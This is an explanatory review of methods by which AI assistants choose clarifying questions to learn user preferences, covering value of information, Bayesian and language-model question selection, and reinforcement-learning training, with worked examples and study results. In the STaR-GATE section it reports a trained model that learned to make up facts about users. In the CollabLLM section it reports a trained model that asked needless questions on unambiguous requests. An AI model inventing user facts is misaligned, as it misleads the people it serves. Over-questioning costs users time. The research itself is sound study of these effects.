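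$$\text{EVOI}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}\big[U(y,m) \mid v_c = v\big]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}\big[U(y,m)\big]$$

A question's value of information is the expected quality of the best response after hearing the answer, minus that of the best response without it. An answer that would leave the response unchanged has no value, however informative it is. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) traces the idea to Howard (1966) and gives the example of a recruiter who could ask whether a candidate would relocate or whether the candidate prefers coffee to tea. Either answer can provide one bit of information, but only the first is of much use to a recruiter. The methods of Chajewska et al. and of Boutilier and colleagues also take this approach, looking for the answer that would most improve a decision or recommendation.

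In the two-type example, suppose the assistant works for a hospital whose house style fixes the tone. It can still choose whether to include formal definitions and whether to use a step-by-step layout. It loses 3 points for leaving out definitions the user wanted, 1 point for including unwanted ones, and 1 point for using the wrong layout. It should therefore include definitions whenever the probability that the user wants them is above 0.25. An answer about tone would move that probability from 0.55 to either 0.391 or 0.744, so the assistant would include definitions whatever the answer.

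| Question | Entropy (bits) | Information gain about type (bits) | Value for the response (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational tone | 0.993 | 0.397 | 0 |
| Formal definitions | 0.993 | 0.191 | 0.45 |
| Step-by-step layout | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Ranking the questions by value gives the exact reverse of ranking them by information. The costs were chosen to produce this, but the situation is plausible, since many assistants have a fixed house style or safety rules that some preferences cannot change.

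In principle, the assistant should maximize value, but calculating it for written answers takes a lot of compute. With 15 criteria and five possible values for each, the assistant would have to write and score 75 candidate responses before its first question. Bose and colleagues instead use uncertainty sampling and information gain, along with randomized versions that are more likely to choose higher-scoring questions. None of these rules accounts for how much a criterion would count in PrefAlign. A compromise that takes less compute would be to minimize the expected squared error in the predicted profile, weighting each criterion by its likely importance.

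### When answers cannot change the best order

The form of the belief model determines whether each question needs to depend on the user's last answer. In one common model, it never needs to.

Suppose all preferences are jointly Gaussian, with means, variances and correlations that are already known. Take two criteria with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. If the user's answer on the first is $a$, then the second has

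$$\text{mean} = 0.6\,a, \qquad \text{variance} = 1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$$

A user who answers 2 gets a prediction of 1.2 on the other criterion, and one who answers −1 gets −0.6. The variance is 0.64 in both cases. The same holds with any number of criteria. If $A$ is the set the assistant has asked about and $U$ the rest, the remaining covariance is

$$\Sigma_{U \mid A} = \Sigma_{UU} - \Sigma_{UA}\,\Sigma_{AA}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{AU}$$

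which contains no answers at all, only the choice of questions. The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its variance, so uncertainty sampling and information gain each give one order of questions that is the same for every user. A developer could even work out the best set of questions before the first user arrives, since there are only 3,003 ways to choose five criteria from 15.

In this model, an assistant could ask every user the same five questions and still give each one a different, well-fitted response. Its adaptivity, meaning how often the next question differs when two users answer the same question differently, would be 0%, but no adaptive order could reduce its uncertainty further. Low adaptivity therefore does not prove that a question policy is bad. It is a bad sign if the assistant also ignores the answers when it writes the response, or if preferences have a structure that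 the fixed order does not use.

Expected value of information is a partial exception, because the best order of questions can depend on the user's earlier answers. The order is still fixed if the response only has to be close to the user's wishes, as measured by squared error. But if the assistant must make a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to include a proof, a question is more valuable when the current prediction is near the point where the choice would change, and the earlier answers determine how near it is.

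In a mixture model, the answers also affect the remaining uncertainty. The entropy of the user's type is 0.684 bits after a yes to conversational tone and 0.503 bits after a no. With more types, the answer can change which question the assistant should ask next. Suppose there are two casual types who differ mainly in whether they like humour, and two formal types who differ mainly in whether they want citations. The assistant should then ask about humour after a yes to conversational tone and about citations after a no.

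### CAPE's score for its regression model

In CAPE's regression, the prediction for criterion $c$ has variance $z^\top \Sigma_c z + \sigma^2$, where $z$ encodes the answers so far. To score a question, Bose and colleagues add up the expected fall in this variance over the other criteria:

$$I(c \mid \mathcal{H}_t) = \sum_{c' \neq c} \Big[\text{Var}[v_{c'} \mid \mathcal{H}_t] - \mathbb{E}_{v}\,\text{Var}[v_{c'} \mid \mathcal{H}_t, (c, v)]\Big]$$

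They call this information gain. The values of the answers enter the variance through $z$, so unlike in the Gaussian model, the order of questions can depend on them. But the score doesn't necessarily behave like an information gain, as a simple case shows. (The analysis in the rest of this subsection is the author's own and does not come from Bose and colleagues.)

Suppose $\Sigma_c$ is diagonal, which means that the errors in the estimated weights are unrelated to one another. Each criterion $j$ that the assistant has asked about contributes an indicator of 1 and a normalized answer $u_j$. The variance is then

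$$\text{Var}[v_c \mid \mathcal{H}_t] = \sigma^2 + s_0^2 + \sum_{j\ \text{asked}} \left(s_j^2 + u_j^2\, r_j^2\right)$$

where $s_0^2$, $s_j^2$ and $r_j^2$ are the variances of the intercept, the indicator's weight and the answer's weight. No term is negative, so no answer can lower the variance. With invented values of 0.50 for the noise, 0.02 for the intercept, 0.03 for the indicator and 0.05 for the answer, the variance starts at 0.52. It rises to 0.55 if the user strongly rejects a conversational tone ($u = 0$) and to 0.60 if they strongly want one ($u = 1$).

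In this case the score is never positive, whereas a true information gain is never negative. The question that adds the least variance scores highest. This is usually a question about a criterion that came up often among earlier users, so the model has learned the question's weights precisely. Such a question could still be a decent choice, since users are more likely to care about a common criterion, but that isn't the reason for using information gain.

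The user's answers affect the choice of the next question only by changing its expected value of $u^2$, so the rule favours criteria where the expected answer is near 0. If the scale were reversed and the weight variances were the same, the rule would favour criteria at the opposite end, so some of its adaptivity would come from how the developers coded the scale.

The real covariances need not be diagonal. If an indicator was on for most earlier users, errors in its weight tend to offset errors in the intercept, so answering that question can lower the variance. But $z^\top \Sigma_c z$ still measures only how precisely the earlier data determine the weights for this pattern of answers. The formula doesn't account for an answer about tone explaining part of the variation in formal definitions, as it does in the Gaussian example, where the variance falls from 1 to 0.64. The regression includes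 that variation in $\sigma^2$, which stays fixed.

Uncertainty sampling has a similar problem in this model. Because the noise term is the same for every criterion, the criterion with the highest variance is the one whose weights are least certain. That may be a criterion with few earlier users rather than one on which users disagree. This may be one reason Bose and colleagues found almost no difference between the selection rules, including random choice. The regression's predictions are unaffected because they depend on the estimated weights, not on how the assistant picks its questions. A jointly Gaussian model would give a proper information gain with little extra computation, but its question order would be fixed.

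### Planning ahead and knowing when to stop

All these rules evaluate a question only one step ahead. Suppose a user wants numbered steps, plain prose, a table or a diagram, each equally likely, and the assistant may ask yes-or-no questions. It could ask "Do you want a table?" or "Do you want something visual?", which covers both the table and the diagram. Either question raises its chance of choosing the right format from 25% to 50%, so the two have equal one-step value. But with a second question, the assistant can reach 100% if it began with "something visual" and only 75% if it began with the table.

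Choosing by information gain gives the better first question here, at 1 bit against 0.811 bits. This is a practical reason to use information gain even when value is the real goal, because narrowing down the possibilities now often makes the next question more useful. Bose and colleagues similarly argue that choosing one question at a time loses little in CAPE, since each answer updates the predictions for all the other criteria.

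Their mixture model also helps because it treats the criteria as independent within each type of user. On average, a question therefore reveals less about the type after other questions than it would have at the start. This rules out a problem Boutilier noted, in which two questions are worthless individually but decisive together. For instance, one type of user might give matching answers to two questions and another type opposite answers, with every individual answer equally likely. Choosing one question at a time can still miss the best sequence, but it won't overlook such a pair.

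Full planning takes a lot of computation because the number of possible conversations multiplies with each question. With 15 criteria and five possible answers to each, there are 75 possible conversations of one question, 5,250 of two and about 1.1 billion of five. Looking two questions ahead would be easy with a model as small as CAPE's. For longer plans, Bose and colleagues suggest methods that explore only a sample of the possible conversations, but they didn't test any. They expect planning to help only a little because their one-step rules all scored about the same. This evidence is indirect, since none of those rules involves planning ahead. They expect planning to matter more with tighter budgets, weaker belief models or criteria of very unequal importance.

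If each question carries a penalty, as in Boutilier's formulation, the assistant can stop when no question's expected benefit exceeds the penalty. In the hospital example, with a penalty of 0.1 points per question, it would ask about layout and definitions but not tone. With a penalty of 0.47 points, it would ask only about layout.

One-step value can also make an assistant stop too early. In the example with four formats, count a correct format as 1 point and subtract 0.3 points for each question. The first question raises the chance of success by only 0.25, so the assistant would ask nothing. Two questions would raise it by 0.75, which is more than the 0.6 points subtracted for asking them.

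Information gain alone does not determine when to stop asking questions, because it is measured in bits, which cannot be compared directly with the user's time. Someone has to decide how much a better answer is worth to the user. Stopping is easier in guessing games because a correct guess ends the game, while an assistant gets no such confirmation that it has found the right preference profile. Asking a fixed number of questions at least lets users know what to expect, but users whose wishes are already clear get as many questions as those whose wishes are still unclear.

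### Questions in free-form language

So far the assistant has chosen from a list of criteria, but an ordinary conversation has no such list, and the possible questions and answers are unlimited. Two methods from 2024 combined a language model with a conventional statistical model. One of them, PEBOL, by Austin and colleagues, recommends items that have written descriptions. It uses a language model to score how well each description fits what the user has said, then uses the scores to update a probability distribution for how much the user would like each item. A standard decision rule selects an item, and a language model writes a question about some aspect of it.

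In OPEN, by Handa and colleagues, a language model proposes features on which options might differ, and a Bayesian model then estimates how much weight the user gives each feature. The Bayesian model assumes that choices between two options follow the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as Arcanjo and colleagues' choice formula when that formula is applied to two options. Choudhury and colleagues think this approach is good for well-bounded problems, but doubt that one can specify such a model for very large and complex sets of possibilities.

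Their own method, BED-LLM, does not use a separate statistical model. It can infer any piece of text, such as the name of an animal or a paragraph about someone's taste in films. Each turn works as follows.

1. The language model lists a varied set of hypotheses that fit the conversation so far. The method then checks each hypothesis against every earlier answer and rejects it if the model gives that answer a probability below 0.2 under the hypothesis. Hypotheses from the previous turn stay if they fit the latest answer. All the survivors get equal weight.
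2. The language model proposes candidate questions with a fixed set of possible answers. In some tasks it also sees the hypotheses and must find questions that divide them about evenly.
3. For each question $x$ and hypothesis $\theta_n$, the language model gives the probability of every possible answer $y$. From these, the method estimates the information gain.
4. The assistant asks the question with the highest estimate and adds the answer to the conversation.

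The estimate is

$$\text{EIG}(x) \approx \mathrm{H}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p(y \mid \theta_n, x)\right] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{H}\big[p(y \mid \theta_n, x)\big]$$

This is the calculation from the two-type example, with $N$ hypotheses instead of two types. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which the target is a famous person. "Is this person European?" divides the candidates well, and the answer is fairly clear for each of them, so it scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal to death metal?" is almost as uncertain, but it would stay uncertain even if one knew who the person was, so the question scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01. Several earlier methods left out the subtraction, so they could have chosen either question.

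The subtraction needs no extra probabilities, because both terms use the same ones. Measuring the uncertainty over hypotheses directly would require sensible probabilities for whole paragraphs, which language models rarely produce. The subtraction instead uses their probabilities for a few multiple-choice answers, which are more dependable.

The filter is necessary because language models don't reliably keep track of a conversation. GPT-4o-mini suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks even after being told that the person was male and associated with civil rights. Models also tend to repeat the same few answers. In another game, 200 independent requests for a famous person who fitted the clues produced mostly a handful of names, often Vincent van Gogh.

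Choudhury and colleagues tested BED-LLM on the game 20 Questions with six language models and three sets of 100 targets each (animals, celebrities and things). They also changed one component at a time. The averages below come from the success rates they report for the 18 combinations of model and target set.

| Method | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| BED-LLM | 70.7 |
| BED-LLM with entropy instead of information gain | 57.6 |
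| Question that splits the hypotheses most evenly | 55.4 |
| BED-LLM with uncertainty measured over hypotheses | 42.2 |
| Language model reasons in writing, then asks | 39.5 |
| Language model picks from BED-LLM's candidate questions | 38.6 |
| Language model asks without further help | 30.3 |
| BED-LLM without the filter | 26.8 |

The filter matters most. Without it, BED-LLM did slightly worse than a language model that chose its own questions freely. Using information gain instead of entropy adds another 13 points, far more than Bose and colleagues gained from their choice of rule. One likely reason is that CAPE chooses from 15 criteria already judged relevant to the task, so there are few useless questions to avoid. A language model that invents its own questions can produce useless ones, such as the one about thrash metal. The game also suits information gain because the only goal is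 to identify the target.

With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the extra calculation meant that BED-LLM took about two and a half hours to run on the whole set of animals, compared with 26 minutes when the model asked questions without it. Measuring uncertainty over hypotheses took 41 hours and gave worse results.

Choudhury and colleagues also ran a harder test, on film preferences. They took 200 people's ratings from the MovieLens database and had OpenAI's o3 write a paragraph about each person's taste. A language model given this paragraph played the user and answered five multiple-choice questions, each with a "none of the above" option. After every answer, the assistant recommended ten films, and the simulated user rated them from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than the other methods' did, but its advantage over simply asking was smaller than in 20 Questions.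 The advantage was clearest when the assistant and the simulated user were models from different families. Choosing questions by entropy instead of information gain gave no improvement over simply asking. People disagree about ice cream, for example, so the answer to a question about it has high entropy but reveals nothing about their taste in films.

For films, the method also aimed for fewer hypotheses, at least five per turn compared with 15 in the guessing game. Choudhury and colleagues varied the number in only one game, where the ranking of five candidate questions had settled by ten hypotheses. Five may be too few for something as varied as taste in films. The ratings came from real people, but language models produced the profiles, the answers and the final scores.

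BED-LLM doesn't need data from earlier users, so it can be used when CAPE has nothing to learn from. However, it has to rely on the language model for information about which tastes go together, so the doubts about correlations in simulated profiles also apply to it.

### Asking real people

The best evidence on how people respond to a language model's questions comes from Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. (The first author is not the Li of *PrefDisco*.) In their approach, generative active task elicitation (GATE), they prompted a June 2023 version of GPT-4 to ask informative questions that were easy to answer. They used no belief model and did not calculate information gain.

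They registered the experiments and analyses in advance and recruited 388 people, with 20 to 30 for each combination of method and task. Each participant spent five minutes telling the system what they wanted. The participant and the model then judged the same new cases separately, and the score depended on the probability the model had given to the participant's own judgment. There were three tasks:

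- In content recommendation, the model predicted which of 16 online articles a participant would like.
- In moral reasoning, it predicted whether they would find it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread in 28 different situations.
- In email validation, it predicted which of 54 addresses they would consider well formed. This task is about what people believe, so it is only loosely related to preferences.

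GPT-4 either invented examples for the participant to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended questions. In all three tasks, Li and colleagues compared these methods with having participants write their own instructions. In the article task, they also had participants label real examples, chosen either at random or to cover a range of subjects. A method scored higher on the main measure if it improved the predictions early in the five minutes or made them more accurate by the end.

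Open-ended questions did better than the existing methods on articles and email addresses, and about as well on the moral cases. The email gain is less certain, because only the invented examples were significantly better there than asking nothing. Participants rated how mentally demanding the process was, from 1 to 7. Answering the model's questions was no more demanding than writing instructions, and often less so. Judging examples and answering yes-or-no questions were the easiest, but they did not always work best.

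Li and colleagues describe the goal as minimizing a weighted sum of the user's effort and the mismatch between the model's judgments and the user's, which is relevant to when an assistant should stop asking questions. A yes-or-no question takes less effort to answer than an open-ended one, so an assistant might reasonably ask more of them. The experiments held the time fixed and did not optimize this sum, so the right weights are unknown.

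In *PrefDisco*, by contrast, questions often made responses worse, but the task was different. GATE specified exactly what kind of judgment its model had to predict, and the model did not have to turn the answers into a well-written explanation, so its questions could stay on the subject. GATE's experiments show that people can give a language model useful information in five minutes without much effort. Because all the questions came from prompting alone, the experiments do not show whether a better rule for choosing questions would elicit more information in that time.

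### What language models choose to ask about

An assistant that relies on prompting uses the language model's judgment of what is worth knowing instead of a selection rule. De Lima and Yang studied this judgment in 11 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model short arguments on 71 controversial topics, such as school uniforms, and asked whether each argument contained information worth pursuing for a given objective. A model's score was the probability it gave to "Yes".

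The models' scores often differed, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.60 for most pairs. All of the models gave high scores to one argument about multi-party systems when the objective was that topic. When the objective was opposing collectivism, several scored the same argument near 1, while the three Qwen models scored it at or near 0.

These differences added up over a conversation. At each step of a simulated interview, the model chose one of seven views to ask about, four of them on the current topic, and a simulated respondent confirmed the chosen view with 50% probability. Over 100 steps, Phi-4-mini covered 23 topics on average and Qwen2.5-14B covered 45, compared with 33 for random choice. The prompt did not specify breadth or depth. A developer who switches language models may therefore change what the assistant learns about its users, even with the same prompt.

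Language models' scores differ most from information gain when a question repeats an earlier one. Once a user has given a reliable answer, asking for it again has no information gain, so a Bayesian rule avoids it automatically. De Lima and Yang had language models score views that closely resembled one the respondent had already confirmed. With a prompt stating that repeated information was less valuable, showing Qwen2.5-14B the history lowered its average score for these views from 0.823 to 0.257. With a neutral prompt, the score barely changed, from 0.899 to 0.887. Qwen2.5-7B did not lower its score under either prompt. Larger models generally responded better to the instruction, but showing the history without it did not reliably lower the score for any model tested with both prompts.

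The simulation leaves out a good deal. The models never wrote actual questions, the respondent's answers were coin flips that didn't reflect one person's consistent views, and the subject was political opinion, not how someone wants an answer written. De Lima and Yang also have in mind interviews where the most valuable discovery may be unplanned, such as learning that a job candidate once worked at NASA. An assistant writing a response has a clearer goal, so it can judge a question by how much the user's answer would improve the response.

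## Training a question policy by multi-turn reinforcement learning

A developer can use reinforcement learning to train a language model to ask better questions. The model tries something, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned high rewards. Here, each attempt is a whole conversation, and the reward is usually a terminal reward, a single score given to the whole conversation after the final response. The developer doesn't have to specify a belief model or a rule for choosing questions.

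### One training step

Bose and colleagues trained such a policy to compare with CAPE. They started from Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm Shao and colleagues published in 2024.

1. The training program picks a task, such as a medical exam question, and a simulated user with a hidden preference profile.
2. The model asks five questions, one at a time, and the simulated user answers each.
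3. The model writes down the preferences it has found, and GPT-4.1 uses them to write a response to the task.
4. A judge scores the response against the user's true profile. This PrefAlign score is the reward.
5. The program collects a group of eight conversations that began from the same prompt. It then adjusts the model so that those with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

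Each step uses eight such groups, which makes 64 conversations and 320 answers but only 64 rewards. Even 100 steps would take 6,400 conversations, so researchers generally train with simulated users.

GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better a conversation did than the rest of its group. For $G$ conversations with rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_G$, the advantage of conversation $i$ is

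$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

This example, with invented rewards, uses a group of four conversations with two questions each. The user cares only about conversational tone and formal definitions, out of everything the assistant might ask about.

| Conversation | First question | Second question | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conversational tone | Formal definitions | 4.4 | +1.46 |
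| 2 | Conversational tone | Humour | 3.8 | +0.37 |
| 3 | Analogies | Formal definitions | 3.2 | −0.73 |
| 4 | Analogies | Storytelling | 3.0 | −1.10 |

The mean reward is 3.6 and the standard deviation is 0.548, so the first conversation has an advantage of (4.4 − 3.6) / 0.548 = 1.46. Leaving out some refinements, the model's parameters $\theta$ then move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(q_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})$$

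where $q_{i,t}$ is question $t$ of conversation $i$ and $h_{i,t}$ is everything that came before it. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the change in the parameters that makes the question more likely. Since $A_i$ has no index for the question, every question in a conversation receives the same credit.

Training makes the useless question about humour in conversation 2 more likely, because the conversation as a whole did well. It also makes the useful question about formal definitions in conversation 3 less likely. Averaged across conversations 1 and 3, the advantage of the question about formal definitions is 0.37, the same as that of the question about humour. Over many more conversations, the useful question should have the higher average. Working out which of several earlier choices led to a later reward is called credit assignment, and GRPO relies on this averaging to do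 it.

Dividing by the standard deviation puts the advantages of all groups on the same scale, however much their rewards vary. Rewards of 3.608, 3.602, 3.596 and 3.594 would give the same four advantages as in the table, although differences that small could easily be noise in the judge's scores. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the group has no effect on the model.

It also matters whether all the conversations in a group involve the same user. If they don't, some conversations will score higher just because their users were easier to satisfy, and training will credit the model's questions for the difference. In their published description, Bose and colleagues don't specify whether each group had a single user.

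Two safeguards limit how far a step can move the model. Within each step, Bose and colleagues update the model on eight conversations at a time, so by the end it differs from the model that held the conversations. Clipping removes the incentive to change the probability of any piece of text by more than about 20% within the step. A small penalty also discourages the model from drifting far from the original Llama.

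### The appeal of training

The reward depends on the final response, so training doesn't require a list of criteria. Unlike CAPE, a trained language model can ask any question in any wording, and one question can cover several criteria. Bose and colleagues still gave their main version a list of criteria, but they also trained a version that had to come up with its own questions.

In principle, training can also produce a policy that plans ahead. In the earlier example with four formats, a terminal reward would favour asking "Do you want something visual?" first, because conversations that began that way would end in the right format more often.

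Perhaps the main advantage of reinforcement learning is that it directly optimizes the quality of the response. Expected value of information has the same aim, but calculating it during a conversation takes too much compute. Reinforcement learning moves this computation into training, so the trained model only has to write its next question. The reward also reflects how well the response-writing model can act on a preference. If that model writes poor analogies, asking about analogies will earn less reward.

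Bose and colleagues' version has only some of these advantages. A fixed GPT-4.1 writes the responses, so training can improve the questions and the list of preferences but not the writing. The prompt also tells the questioner to list only preferences supported by the conversation, which discourages it from inferring the rest. The method still needs data about users, because the simulated users and the judge rely on the same kind of complete profiles that CAPE learns from.

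### Keeping the best of ten conversations

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler method that learns only from the best conversations. It collected 550 everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, and had GPT-4 invent 110 personas. For each of 25,500 combinations of request and persona, GPT-4 saw the persona and wrote a "gold" response. In training, Mistral 7B held ten conversations for each combination, asking up to three questions in each without seeing the persona. A larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, played the user.

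The score of a conversation $s$ about task $t$ was

$$\log p_{\text{base}}(g \mid t, s)$$

which is the log-probability that the original Mistral 7B gives to the gold response $g$ after reading the conversation. A conversation scores well if the user's answers make GPT-4's response easier to predict, so the method needs no judge during training. Andukuri and colleagues kept the best of the ten conversations and fine-tuned the original model on its questions. The fine-tuned model then produced the conversations for the next round. As in GRPO, all the questions in a chosen conversation count equally. Unlike in GRPO, the bad conversations do not push the model away from anything.

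After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to the original model's in 72% of about 300 comparisons. Better questions explain only part of this gain, most of which seems to come from using the answers better. When the original model wrote its responses from the trained model's conversations, it won at most 57% of comparisons, and only 50% after the third round. Andukuri and colleagues had also trained the model to write a response at the end of each chosen conversation, using a response from the previous round's model as the example.

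This part of the training was necessary because training on the questions alone lowered the win rate. The model kept asking questions and lost the ability to respond. Using the gold responses as examples didn't work either, because they contained facts about the persona that had never come up in the conversation, so the model learned to make up facts about the user.

The gold responses are also a questionable target. One persona, Zara, is an astrophysicist in the Andes who receives mysterious letters, and her gold response about job interviews compares unexpected questions to those letters. The score therefore rewards questions that bring out details like the letters, even if a real user would find them out of place in the answer.

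The trained model did somewhat worse with simulated users it had not trained with. Its best win rate was 65% when Mistral 7B simulated the user and 62% when Gemma 7B did. Andukuri and colleagues suggest that these models may be less capable of simulating users, and they recommend training with several user models.

### Scoring each reply by its likely consequences

GRPO and STaR-GATE both compare complete conversations. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead compare different replies at the same point in a conversation. To score a reply, they simulate several ways the conversation could continue and average the results:

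$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R^*(t_{1:j} \cup f \mid g)\right]$$

Here $m_j$ is the assistant's reply at turn $j$, $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including that reply, $f$ is a possible continuation and $g$ is the user's goal. Wu and colleagues call this quantity the multiturn-aware reward. They estimate it from three continuations of at most two turns each, with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user.

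The score for a conversation, $R^*$, has three parts:

$$R^* = S - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + J$$

$S$ measures success at the task, such as whether the code passes its tests. The middle term penalizes the amount of text the user must read and write, counted in tokens (words or parts of words). $J$ is a score from 0 to 1 that a language-model judge gives for qualities such as how engaging the conversation is.

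In one example, a user asks for a Python function that splits a text file into words. Reply A gave code immediately, but the code also removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for. Reply B asked about the user's requirements first. A judge that looked only at immediate helpfulness preferred A. Both replies scored zero on task success alone, because A's code was wrong and B contained no code. After two or three simulated turns, B scored much higher because the user's answers had led to correct code.

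This scores each reply separately. A good question can score well even if the actual conversation later goes wrong, because the score comes from newly simulated continuations. The method requires extra simulation for every candidate reply, and an average of three continuations is still a noisy estimate.

Wu and colleagues say that earlier multi-turn methods learn from correlations in finished conversations, while their method, CollabLLM, estimates the causal effect of a reply. This would overstate the difference between CollabLLM and GRPO, because GRPO also tries alternatives and compares their results. The main difference is that GRPO's conversations branch at the first question, while CollabLLM's branch at every reply.

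To create training data, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write alternative replies in simulated conversations about documents, coding and mathematics, and ranked the replies by their reward. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B in four ways. Supervised fine-tuning copies the best replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the better reply in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Offline DPO uses only the stored data, while online DPO continues training on new conversations that the model produces. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm, starts from the supervised model and also trains on new conversations that the model produces.

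| Model | Documents (BLEU) | Code (% passing) | Mathematics (% correct) | Interactivity, documents (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46 |
| Untrained, told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 68 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 82 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 78 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92 |

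BLEU measures how closely a document's wording matches the article the simulated user had in mind. Wu and colleagues report that online DPO improved task performance by an average of 18.5% in relative terms over the model that was told to ask questions. The absolute gains are only 1.8, 2 and 4 points. The 4-point gain, in mathematics, amounts to eight more correct answers out of 200.

Interactivity rose much more, as expected, because the reward included it. Raters were also instructed to give the top score to an assistant that asks all the relevant questions. The ratings therefore show that the model learned to ask more, but they are weaker evidence that its questions helped.

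The length penalty may not have worked fully as intended. In mathematics, it reached its maximum at 2,000 tokens, but even the most concise model used an average of 2,370 tokens per conversation. Additional text toward the end of an average conversation therefore did not increase the penalty.

Training can also make a model ask too much. In a further test, Wu and colleagues tried the coding-trained model on questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the untrained model and 15.4% for GPT-4o. But it also asked on 27.7% of the unambiguous questions, compared with 9.6% for the untrained model. If fewer than about a third of questions are ambiguous, the trained model chooses wrongly between asking and answering more often than the untrained one.

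These were also questions about missing facts, such as which of two departures the user meant. When Bose and colleagues tested CollabLLM on their preference profiles, it did no better overall than an untrained model, which may be because CollabLLM's reward does not include such a profile.

### CollabLLM with human participants

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the untrained model, the same model told to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Participants made notes on what they wanted to write, then had at least eight exchanges with the assistant. They rated the conversation every three exchanges and the document at the end, from 1 to 10.

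Of CollabLLM's users, 56.9% rated the document very good (9 or 10), compared with 39.3% of the untrained model's users. CollabLLM's users were also more likely to find the assistant highly engaging (63.8% versus 42.6%). They spent 10.4% less time than users of the untrained model and 15.6% less than users of the model told to ask questions. That model often asked unnecessary questions, and one participant complained that it had repeated the same ones "over and over". Training therefore seems to have worked better than simply telling the model to ask questions, at least in efficiency.

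The evidence for better documents is weaker. The percentages are consistent with groups of 58 and 61 people, and with those sizes a simple two-proportion test gives p ≈ 0.055 for the document ratings and p ≈ 0.02 for engagement. The paper's headline 17.6% increase in satisfaction appears to be a difference of 17.6 percentage points in "very good" ratings.

The instructions may also have favoured an assistant that asks questions. Participants were told to share their notes gradually instead of pasting them all in at once, which left the assistant something to ask about. In ordinary use, some people would paste everything into the first message. One participant also said that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

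Even so, this study provides better evidence than the simulations do that training can make an assistant's questions more welcome to real people. It does not show whether the assistant learned how a particular person likes things explained, because nobody measured the participants' preferences independently.

### Learning to predict the value of a question

In 2024, Martin, Boutilier and colleagues, in *Model-Free Preference Elicitation*, considered reinforcement learning for a recommender system but chose a method that makes more use of the structure of the problem. Every conversation consists of questions and answers followed by one recommendation, so they trained neural networks to predict two things from stored conversations. One is the probability $P(r \mid h, q)$ that a user with history $h$ will give response $r$ to question $q$. The other is $\text{EU}(h)$, how much the user will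 like the recommendation if the conversation ends at $h$. The expected result of asking $q$ is then

$$\text{PEU}(q \mid h) = \sum_r P(r \mid h, q)\,\text{EU}(h \cdot (q, r))$$

where $h \cdot (q, r)$ is the history with the new question and response added. Subtracting $\text{EU}(h)$ gives the expected value of information. "Model-free" means that the system has no explicit model of the user's preferences and applies no Bayes' rule. It still estimates the value of each question before asking it, whereas GRPO only adjusts the probability of questions after seeing how conversations turned out.

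The method was tested on two sets of film ratings and one set of Amazon music reviews. The system could ask up to ten yes-or-no questions about genres or tags, and the simulated user had a 10% chance of leaving at each step. The model-free system's recommendations were as good as or better than those of a Bayesian system, and it usually chose its questions faster. The Bayesian system had to draw samples from its posterior for every prediction, while the neural network needed just one calculation.

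The simulated users had linear preferences, as the Bayesian system assumed. This makes the result a little more impressive, but it doesn't test the main argument for the model-free method, which is that it should do better when real preferences don't fit such simple assumptions. The training conversations also used randomly chosen questions, which cover the possibilities well but would annoy real users.

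The results give little evidence that planning ahead helps much. Martin and colleagues compared an exhaustive search with a tree search that explores only some of the possible conversations. The exhaustive search gave better recommendations, even though it could look only one question ahead on the two datasets with more possible questions. The tree search may have needed more computation than it was given, so planning ahead may still help.

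### Training a questioner without a terminal reward

*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) avoids credit assignment by giving the model an example of the right question at every step. In the first of the method's two stages, a language model (Gemini 2.0) sorts the information in a complete profile of someone's taste in films from general to specific. It writes a question for each piece of information, then removes the answers one at a time, starting with the most specific, until the profile is empty.

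One profile in the paper includes favourite genres, favourite directors, a liking for silly humour and limited interest in animated musicals. The method removes the detail about animated musicals first, then the directors, then the humour, and finally the genres. Each removal produces a training example that pairs the incomplete profile with the question that would recover the missing detail.

In the second stage, a smaller model (Gemma 7B) learns to produce the question from the incomplete profile. In a conversation, it therefore starts with an empty profile and asks first about genres, then about details. This stage uses supervised learning, without trial and error or a score for a final response.

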